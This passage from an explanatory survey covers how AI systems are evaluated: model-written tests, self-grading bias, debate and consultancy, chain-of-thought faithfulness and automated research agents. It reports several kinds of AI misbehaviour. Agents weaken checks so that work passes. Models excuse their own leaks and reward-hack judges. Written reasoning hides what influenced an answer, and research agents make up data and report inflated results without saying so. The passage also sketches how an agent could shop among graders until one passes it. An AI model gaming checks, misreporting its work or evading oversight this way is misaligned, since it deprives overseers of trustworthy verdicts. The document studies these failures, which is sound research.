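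Hiding the code from the test writer has a drawback too. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from the request alone and ran them on the human developers' correct code. The code passed all the tests in a set only 30% to 56% of the time. Some requests left details open, and correct code can fail if the test writer guesses those details differently from the programmer. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), about 14% to 22% of the tests written by four older models asserted behaviour that the models had made up, and the rates were similar whether they worked from code or from a description.

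### Whether agents' tests improve their work

Writing tests might still help an agent solve more problems. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) looked for this benefit in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The models it used were from late 2025 and differed greatly in how often they wrote tests. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the problems and wrote new test files for 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote them for 97.6%.

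Comparing different models shows little about the tests themselves, so the researchers also changed the instructions, asking two models to write new test files and telling two others not to.

| Model | Instruction | Change in problems solved (of 500) | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write test files | 0 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write test files | −5 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | −13 | −49% |
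| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | −9 | −33% |

Chance could explain all the differences in problems solved. For Kimi, however, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so its tests may have helped somewhat. The agents could still run the tests that came with each project, so forbidding new test files was a weaker change than forbidding all testing.

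The agents may have written the files to see what their programs do. In all five models that wrote enough of these files to study, statements that displayed a value outnumbered statements that checked one. For each problem, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements that displayed a value and 5 that checked one. Much of what looks like testing is this kind of observation, which can help an agent understand the code but provides no independent evidence that the code is right.

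### What model-written tests do well

Agents do much better at writing tests for code that already works. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and had three agents write new ones. The researchers then planted small faults in the code, such as changing a plus sign to a minus, and counted how many each set of tests caught.

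| Author of the tests | Planted faults caught | Lines of code run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with Claude Opus 5 | 82% | 93% |
| Cursor, with Grok 4.6 | 78% | 91% |
| Codex, with GPT-5.6 | 72% | 87% |
| The projects' human developers | 62.5% | 76% |

The agents' lead shrank as projects grew, and on the largest projects, with 5,000 to 10,000 lines of code, Codex did about as well as the human developers. Commercial software may also have better human-written tests than these projects did. Still, Codex needed about two minutes per project and Claude Code about twenty, so a company with untested code could gain a lot for little money.

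These results are compatible with the poor ones above because the planted faults change what the code does. A test that records the code's present behaviour will catch such a change, but it will also preserve any mistake the code already contains. In 75 of 675 Codex runs (11.1%), the researchers found that the agent had kept a flawed expected answer or weakened a check until it no longer tested what it should. In some of these runs, the agent had recognised the behaviour as wrong.

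Model-written tests can also strengthen an existing evaluation if researchers check them against solutions they already trust. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), the original tests for a set of programming problems accepted an average of 8.27% of wrong solutions. Adding model-written tests reduced the average to 2.11%, and the rate did not rise for any problem. But for 134 of 257 problems, the new tests rejected some solutions that had counted as correct. The researchers could see this because they had trusted solutions, and they dropped some of the affected problems.

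Model-written tests should be compared with existing tests, which are also imperfect. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), experts rechecked 216 program repairs that had passed the tests and rejected four. For a sample from LiveCodeBench, a widely used set of programming problems, the rate of wrongly accepted solutions was 6.5%.

Yuan and colleagues also make a longer-term argument for model-written tests. They argue that models master new tests quickly, companies want tests for their own specialised uses, and human writers may eventually be unable to set questions that challenge the best models. The need is real, but a model's answer key is also most likely to be wrong on difficult questions. Their experiments don't show that a model can write a reliable key to questions that no person could answer.

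Letting a model write the questions while people control the answers avoids much of this problem. Cuadron and Gupta came close to this by using Claude Opus 4.8 and related models to write most of the requests from the developers' tests and notes, while the developers' hidden tests decided every result. Opus 4.8 finished last of the ten models, completing 39% of the series. Helping write the requests did not make it place first, though this is only one case, and it might have done worse still on requests from another source.

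A model can also write useful tests if it isn't being ranked itself. Xu and colleagues found that Gemini, GPT and Claude largely agreed when they ranked three weaker open models on tests they had written. The tests were least trustworthy for choosing between the models that wrote them, or between models of similar quality.

### Training on self-written problems and answers

Developers also let models write problems, answer them, train on the answers and repeat the process. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that a model may write problems it cannot reliably answer, and that the resulting errors can grow from round to round.

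*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence because the researchers compared the training answers with reference answers after training. The model answered each problem either directly or by combining the answers to smaller problems.

| Task and method | Correct answers in the first round | Correct answers in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of repeated symbols, answered directly | 87.1% | 54.9% |
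| Bash (computer commands), answered directly | 7.9% | 0.5% |
| Bash, assembled | 90.6% | 80.6% |
| Finding a route on a grid, assembled | 99.1% | 93.8% |

Accuracy fell in every case, though assembling the answers slowed the decline. The problems also became larger and harder each round, which explains some of the decline. It is impossible to tell from these figures how much came from the model learning its own mistakes.

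This decline can be avoided. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), two older mathematics models from the Qwen2.5 family labelled an existing collection of problems over three rounds, and their answers became steadily more accurate. The models did not write the problems, and they trained only on the 70% of selected answers they were most certain about. Selecting answers this way works if a model is usually right when it is certain, which a small model may not be. In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025), a small model that reads images and text answered each question seven times and trained on the most common answer, and its accuracy fell. The researchers suspect that the seven answers were too similar, so agreement among them mostly reinforced early mistakes.

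Self-written problems can be flawed even if their answers are right. *R-Diverse* (2026) examines systems in which one model writes questions and another learns to solve them. Such systems often improve at first and then stall or get worse. One cause is that the question writer returns to earlier kinds of question, or writes questions that look new but require the same skills. A score on those questions would keep rising while the solver learned little, much as repetitive texts helped translators on their own tests.

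The more promising designs get the answers from a source other than the model. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a small model with about four billion parameters (adjustable numerical values) proposed its own problems, and an interpreter, the software that runs computer code, supplied the answers. Training on these problems roughly doubled the model's accuracy on a new exam. The interpreter produces the code's actual output even if the model misunderstands the code. But running code doesn't show whether it does what a customer wanted, so this method suits questions that a computer can answer by calculation.

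## Experiments on models that grade themselves or pick their grader

A computer can determine what code outputs by running it, but it can't determine that way whether a summary is good or medical advice is sound. Developers often ask a model to judge such work, sometimes the same model that produced it. Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score its own output higher than it deserves. It is hard to measure because someone has to establish what score the output deserves.

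### Why a raw preference proves little

Suppose one model's answers are better than another's in 80 of 100 cases. If both models judge every pair correctly, the first picks its own answer 80 times and the second picks its own 20 times. The first model appears to favor itself, but neither is biased. If the first model picked its own answer 90 times, at least ten of those choices would be mistakes.

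Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, started much of the research on whether models favour their own work. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then choose between their own summary and one by another model or a person. If two models agree about quality, their preferences for their own summaries must add up to 100%. For example, if GPT-4 prefers its own with 70% confidence, GPT-3.5 should prefer its own with 30%. The total was above 100% for every pair of models, so at least one model in each pair overrated its own summaries, though the total cannot show which.

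Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Training on 500 articles raised accuracy above 90% for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and the trained models that recognised their own text better also preferred it more. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. The models were also unreliable judges, since swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time.

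### How much of the preference is deserved

Questions with known answers can show whether a model's preference for its own answers is deserved. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Models that solved more problems preferred their own answers more often, and were usually right to. In mathematics, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and the largest Qwen2.5 model chose its own, that choice was right about 97% of the time.

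When the same model's answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. This is compatible with the earlier result because a strong model makes few mistakes, so most of its self-preference is justified even if it catches hardly any of them. But catching mistakes is the main reason to have a grader. In mathematics, even if the model always chose its own answer when it was correct, it would be only 1.16 times as likely to choose a correct answer of its own as a wrong one, so its approval is very weak evidence that the answer is correct.

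A model that chooses its own wrong answer may find the question too hard to judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong or inferior answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question. If the judge chose that answer just as readily, authorship did not cause its mistake. The paper repeated four earlier studies this way, using 37,448 comparisons, and on average only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained.

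For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the preference for their own summaries reversed on the news articles that Panickssery and colleagues had used. The two models were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose their own summary when it was the worse one than to choose another model's worse summary. GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, so this result depends on its judgment.

Results also varied widely around the average. In mathematics, the largest Qwen2.5 model favoured its own wrong answers by 20 points more than other models' wrong answers, although this figure is based on only 20 problems. A Llama model of similar size showed no such preference. On factual questions, the gap was 19 points for the same Qwen model and 23 for a newer Llama model. Larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference after the correction, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

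The correction changes the explanation for self-grading's failures more than it supports using self-grading. A judge that accepts every model's wrong answers is fairer than one that accepts only its own, but it still marks wrong answers as correct. For these questions, a developer needs a grader that can solve them or has a reliable answer key.

Open-ended work has no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used three other models as "gold judges" to estimate quality. This controls for quality only as well as those models can judge it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) shows why a control is needed. Among its ten judges, Kimi K2.6 gave the largest raw advantage to its own selections, but nearly every other judge also ranked those selections among the best. After controlling for quality, the study found no significant self-preference overall, though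 the judges differed considerably.

### The same answer before different judges

Another way to control for quality is to compare how different judges rank the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight recent models and 620 questions from practising doctors in the United States. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers from best to worst without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did.

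The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the study's results. A rank of 1 is the best.

| Model | Average rank from the other judges | Average rank from itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
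| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, the highest share of any model. This alone doesn't show that it was the most biased judge, because the other judges also ranked it first. Opus also had little room to show bias, since its answers could rise by only about one position. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of 89.5% is much harder to justify, because the other judges placed it in the middle of the group.

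These differences slightly overstate how far each model promotes its own answer. The seven other judges also moved their own answers up, which pushed other models' answers down. This effect accounts for an eighth of the average difference, and removing it leaves about 1.07 positions.

A larger uncertainty is whether the other seven judges are right, because the doctors have not finished their own review of the answers. So far, the experiment shows only that judges rank their own answers higher than the other judges do. A model presumably writes what it considers a good answer, and may then rank that answer highly because it applies the same standards. Authors who suggest reviewers with a similar approach to their own benefit in much the same way.

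The two GPT models had the largest self-preference in this experiment. OpenAI's models are also the most common judges in medical AI testing, according to a review that Ansari and colleagues cite. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers had little effect. On 200 of the questions, the average difference was 1.24 positions with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Self-preference was about half as large in 200 simulated consultations with patients, where models judged whole conversations.

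Detailed marking criteria may not help much either. Ansari and colleagues found almost the same self-preference with and without them, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that it persisted even when the criteria were objective. However, that study found much less self-preference when judges applied criteria than when they chose between two answers. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no self-preference under a fixed set of criteria. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored Sonnet's answers slightly higher, by 0.012 and 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. But two models are too few to show that criteria remove the bias in general.

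Models have also preferred their own output to better human work. Hong (2026) reports this in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, based on tests of six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. No model completed any of the tasks to the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch's staff know what good work on these tasks looks like, so this is better evidence that the models' preference for their own work is undeserved than disagreement among models would be.

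### Leniency towards one's own earlier actions

A coding agent often has to decide whether its last action was correct or safe. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this judgment depends on where the action appears. In one version, a model rated a proposed code change that a user's message presented in a new conversation. In the others, it rated the change right after writing it, either in the same reply or in its next one. The change was the same in every version, so its quality could not explain a difference in the ratings.

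The project's own tests showed which changes worked. The table gives the grader's AUROC, which is the chance that it rated a randomly chosen working change above a randomly chosen faulty one.

| What the grader rated | Chance of rating the working change higher |
|---|---|
| Its own change, in a new conversation | 99% |
| Its own change, in its next reply | 92% |
| Its own change, in the same reply | 89% |
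| Another model's change, presented as its own | 99% |

Errors in such comparisons therefore rose from 1 in 100 to as many as 11 in 100. The model's scores rose mainly for its own faulty changes, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not fix the problem.

Some safety judgments changed much more. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when the conversation presented it as their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had apparently just leaked them. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

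Telling a model that it wrote the code usually changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Models rated the code more leniently when it appeared in their own side of the conversation, and most leniently when they had actually written it.

This explains why tests on pre-written examples can overstate a grader's quality. A developer choosing a grader needs actions already known to be good or bad, and so may use ones produced by people or other models. On these examples, asking for a rating in the same conversation looks as accurate as starting a new one, and it can cost less because the model has already processed the text. The developer then sets a threshold for blocking actions and has the model grade its own actions, but it catches fewer bad ones than expected. To find the problem in advance, the developer has to test the grader on actions the grader itself has just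 taken.

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models, all now superseded, on fairly short, simple tasks, so the effect may differ in a long working session. Moving the action to a new conversation largely avoids the effect, and Konstantinou and colleagues found a similar benefit when models wrote tests in a new conversation. However, the judges in the medical experiment favoured their own answers even though they never saw them as part of their own conversation, so a new conversation removes one source of leniency but not a model's general tendency to favour its own kind of answer.

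Asking the judge to reason longer is a less dependable remedy. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced undeserved self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, and Khullar and colleagues saw no consistent improvement when they varied the amount of reasoning.

### Graders that favour related models

Models also favour answers from other models in their own family, so replacing self-grading with grading by a related model can still bias the result. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of older open models in 9,312 judgments, and no judge was shown its own answers. The table shows how often each family's answers won, counting a tie or a choice that reversed with the order of the answers as half a win.

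| Family that wrote the answers | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

With the answers fixed, Qwen and Yi both received the same boost of 7.6 percentage points from their own family's judge. A more obvious method, comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, would have misleadingly shown Qwen as strongly biased and Yi as unbiased, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the weakest.

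Judges' preference for text from their own model family is probably due partly to familiarity. Language models assign probabilities to text, and by this measure, text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable as text from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated preference by 61%, though this does not show that predictability causes it. Answer order was a bigger problem. Reversing the two answers changed the winner in 55% of comparisons.

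A panel of judges from several model families reduces the effect of any one family's preference, but the results still depend on which families are included. Using unbalanced panels changed 18.5% of results compared with a balanced one. Awuni and colleagues also cite research on "preference leakage", in which a grader favours a model trained on text from the same source as the grader. They did not measure this effect, but it suggests that two models with different names and developers can still be related in a way that biases grading. In some experiments, models have also shielded other models from human oversight.

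### When the systems being ranked use the judge

A system that uses its judge internally can come to resemble that judge, which is a practical problem in information retrieval, the field that studies search engines. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* with Umbrela, a tool that has a language model grade how relevant a document is to a search. They used Umbrela's grades to reorder the results of each of 60 systems from a 2024 research competition.

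| Measure | Original systems | After reordering with Umbrela |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between Umbrela's ranking and people's (1 is perfect) | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Pairs of systems on which Umbrela and people disagreed | About 8% | 18% |

The reordering improved the results by human standards, so developers have a good reason to do it. But the twelve reordered systems then scored above 0.95 out of 1 when Umbrela graded them, and only 0.68 to 0.72 when people did.

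This is an extreme case, because every system used the same grades that Umbrela later used to score it. A real system would be more likely to use a similar judge than to have the final grades. The reordering probably also made the systems more alike, and similar systems are harder to rank consistently. The fall in agreement therefore shows what can happen, but it is a poor estimate of how inaccurate existing rankings already are.

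*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* points out that researchers may show that a judge agrees with people about current systems, but developers then build the judge into later systems, for which nobody has checked the agreement. Using several judges or hiding the judge's instructions offers limited protection, because developers can build the same features into their systems. The article therefore recommends collecting fresh human judgments on each new set of submissions.

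It also argues that developers cannot build human judgment into a system, but this is too strong, since Dietz and colleagues warn that a model may be able to predict what human graders will say. Fresh human judgments help most when the graders notice things that a model would not guess.

### When a model's verdicts become its training reward

Reordering search results uses a model's verdicts once, but in training a developer can use them thousands of times as the model's own reward, which makes the model more likely to produce whatever it approves of. Whether this raises accuracy depends on how often the model approves correct answers relative to incorrect ones, the same ratio that determines how much an evaluator can learn from a pass.

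Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, accepts some of its own answers, and learns to reproduce the mix of right and wrong answers it accepted. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the acceptance rate for wrong ones. The table shows the calculation for three graders.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after three rounds |
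|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 82% | 98% |
| 100% | 86% | 64% | 70% |
| 60% | 90% | 50% | 31% |

A model can therefore improve without outside information, as long as it recognises right answers better than it produces them. The last row might apply where a misconception makes a wrong answer look more convincing, or where the grader rewards something other than correctness. In the medical experiment, answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after allowing for who wrote them. Training on these rankings could make answers longer without improving the advice.

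The arithmetic also assumes that the acceptance rates stay fixed. But training rewards the model for any wrong answer that its grader accepts, so the model may learn to produce more of those answers. The grader would then be less accurate than it was when measured before training.

The models trained on their own most certain or most frequent answers also had mixed results. They did not write verdicts, so those experiments are only indirect evidence about self-judged rewards.

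Dietz and colleagues warn of a longer cycle, in which a judge's labels train a system and that system's output then trains the next judge. They argue that small biases could grow with each round, but they did not test this. They suggest checking every round against a fixed set of questions that people have labelled. The model's own scores would not work as a warning, because they can keep rising while its accuracy falls.

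### When a model can choose its grader

In all these experiments, the researchers decided which model graded which work. The results therefore show how much a favourable grader raises a model's score, but not whether a model would pick such a grader if it could.

How much a model gains by choosing its grader depends on how the evaluation uses the grades. In a ranking, GPT-5.6 Sol would gain nearly three places by choosing itself over an average outside judge. GPT-5.6 Terra also ranked itself highly, but it graded strictly, giving its own answers 0.75 points less on a five-point scale than the other judges did. If Terra had to reach a pass mark, it would do better to choose another model. Banning self-grading would not prevent that choice. The factories in Gujarat likewise chose and paid outside firms to audit them.

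An agent could also gain by asking several graders and reporting only a favourable verdict. Suppose each grader passes 90% of good work and 30% of bad work, and their mistakes are independent. If the agent can try three graders and needs only one pass, 99.9% of good work passes, but so does 66% of bad work. Good work is then only 1.5 times as likely to pass as bad work, down from three times with a single grader. The agent doesn't need to know which grader is lenient, and every verdict it reports is genuine.

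A direct experiment would offer an agent several graders of known strictness and record which it chose. In some trials the agent would need a pass to finish its task, and in others it would need only an accurate assessment. If it chose lenient graders more often when it needed a pass, the incentive would be affecting its choice. Sending the same work to a randomly assigned grader as well could show how much the choice changed the verdict. Researchers would have to repeat the test after training, because a model rewarded for passing could learn to favour lenient graders without anyone intending it.

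## Experiments on models that supply the explanations and records a judge reads

Even an unbiased grader can reach the wrong verdict if the model it is judging supplies the material it reads. The material might be an argument for the model's answer, a written account of its reasoning, a research paper or a summary of a finished task. Experiments can show how much such material misleads a judge, because the researchers often know the truth when the judge does not.

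### One advocate or two

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. In a *consultancy*, a single model that had read the story argued for an answer the researchers assigned it, which was wrong half the time. In a *debate*, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers. The models could quote from the story, and software marked the genuine quotations. Both formats had three rounds and the same total word limit.

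| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 54% | 78% |
| Two models arguing for opposite answers | 76% | 88% |

A judge who always believed the consultant would score exactly 50%, so the model judges gained almost nothing from hearing one side. The human judges did better. Their most common mistake in consultancies was failing to get the important quotations from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, which is a case of the consultant selecting the evidence the judge sees.

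Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that seemed most convincing. Judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with a more persuasive consultant. This fits the theory that opponents have reason to reveal information that hurts the other side's case.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. But chatbots aren't told to defend a wrong answer half the time, as consultants are. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore also tested consultants that argued for the answer they chose themselves. These consultants chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending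 on the type of task.

The judges in that study were about as convinced by the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right, so their acceptance was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. Their overall accuracy could still look respectable, because a judge who accepts everything from a consultant that is right 84% of the time will also be right 84% of the time. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, the judges caught many more of the wrong answers but rejected some right ones.

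Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy with assigned answers on all nine of the study's tasks, but it compared less favorably with giving the judge no help. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though every judge did best when it could read the article directly instead of relying on the debaters' descriptions. In subjects such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave little or no benefit, and the weakest judge did better alone.

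### When a second advocate fails to help

Two more recent experiments measured what people thought before and after hearing from the models. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments, and Claude Opus 4.5 made the arguments.

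| Subject and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Little-known science, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known science, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped people in both experiments, and consultancy did not. The large improvement in the science experiment may partly reflect the debate group's low starting accuracy, which was well below the 50% expected from guessing and left more room to improve. Carro and colleagues divided 507 people among five conditions, and with groups that small, chance could explain the nine-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy.

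Models were less consistent judges than people. Without any instilled beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% accuracy after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though chance could explain that fall. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72% to 48%. A developer who replaces human judges with a cheap model could therefore lose accuracy by adding a debate.

Adding judges did not reliably solve this. In panels made up only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority often gave in during discussion, even when they were right. Requiring the panel to agree made its decisions less accurate. Discussion did raise the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from different models, from 58% to 64%. Copies of one model seem to gain little from discussion, as one would expect if they make the same mistakes.

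In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate works. One model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution, and a critic then agreed or disagreed. A weaker model acted as judge and could see the problem and the solution. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions.

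| Model that argued | Judge | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (compatible with chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (compatible with chance) |

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, a developer can measure whether it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and whether the judge checks its objections. The critic's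 opening statement gave nearly all the benefit, so further rounds of argument added little.

A judge is more likely to be misled when its verdicts are used as a training reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. When the model was trained alone, its reward kept rising but its accuracy eventually fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic, trained to convince the judge that solutions were wrong, kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers.

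The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks and so cannot tell when to stop training. But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, but also prevented the critic from fully explaining complicated faults.

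### Whether written reasoning admits what changed an answer

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A supervisor can read it as a record of how the model reached its conclusion, but it was written by the model being judged. Researchers test whether the record is accurate by giving the model a hint and checking whether it mentions using the hint in its reasoning.

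In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a model as influenced by a hint if it switched to that answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. By this measure, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 influenced cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not clearly acknowledge hints more often.

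| Hint | Cases where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor supposedly believes it | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone took it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

Models were therefore most likely to disclose hints that looked like cheating and least likely to disclose hints that appealed to consistency or authority. A supervisor who searches the reasoning for signs of cheating could easily miss these more ordinary influences.

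The percentages depend heavily on the method. Classifying the same responses a second way gave an average of 82.6%. An earlier experiment with a similar design found only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Young used more explicit hints and a different classification method, so the higher figure does not show that models have become more open.

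An explanation that mentions no influence is weak evidence that there was none, even at the higher reporting rates. Suppose hints change half of a model's answers, and its explanations report this 70% of the time and never report an influence that was absent. Then 23% of the answers with no reported influence were still influenced. If the explanations report the influence only 40% of the time, the figure is 37.5%.

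Coding and other agents also get much of their information from tools rather than from the user, which makes their reasoning less informative. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models signs of what a person would like to hear, such as the person's political views. They put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Among answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to adapt to it.

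All 15 models stated this less often when the text came through a tool than when it came in a user message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated the preference directly. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between tools and user messages.

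*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports more encouraging evidence from tests of eleven models in which a hint came as a puzzle or calculation. Some models had to work it out in writing before they could use it, which left a visible trace. Models also tended to write out the steps even when they could have solved the puzzle without doing so. They had no instruction to conceal anything, so the result doesn't show what they would do under pressure to hide a hint. It also concerns hints that take work to decode, while a preference in an email may influence an answer without any calculation.

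### Choices that a finished research paper hides

A research paper is also a selected record, since readers see only the experiments the author chose to report. Some AI systems now carry out the whole research process, from the idea to the finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two of these systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. The researchers invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have seen it in training.

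To test whether AI research systems choose convenient benchmarks (standard tests for comparing methods), Luo and colleagues offered them 20 datasets of varying difficulty under random names and asked for four. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, regardless of difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 took 18% of its choices from the easiest group when it had no earlier results, but 47% when it could see the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for easier datasets. It may have been looking for easy tests, or it may have taken a high score as a sign of a good dataset, but the resulting paper would look equally impressive either way.

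Both AI systems also gave their internal scoring step the test results before it chose which study to develop or report. Researchers normally use one part of the data to choose between methods and keep a separate test set for a single final check. Luo and colleagues gave the scoring step five candidate studies, ranked by their results on the non-test data, and then reversed the test scores so that the best candidate had the worst test score and the worst had the best.

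| System | Chose the best candidate, before → after the reversal | Chose the worst candidate, before → after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% → 43.5% | 1% → 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% → 31.5% | 0% → 49% |

If the five candidates were equally good, picking the one with the highest test score would inflate the reported result by about 1.16 standard errors on average, and the finished paper could omit the other four.

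In another experiment, the researchers randomly changed 20% or 30% of the test labels, which limited accuracy to about 80% or 70%. Three of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs still reported 100%. In five runs, the system made up its own data or used only part of the data provided, and it sometimes did not mention this in its papers. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and did not disclose it in either paper.

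Luo and colleagues then asked an AI auditor, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find four kinds of flaw in these systems' projects. Half of the projects had the flaw being tested for. The auditor was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it saw only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code.

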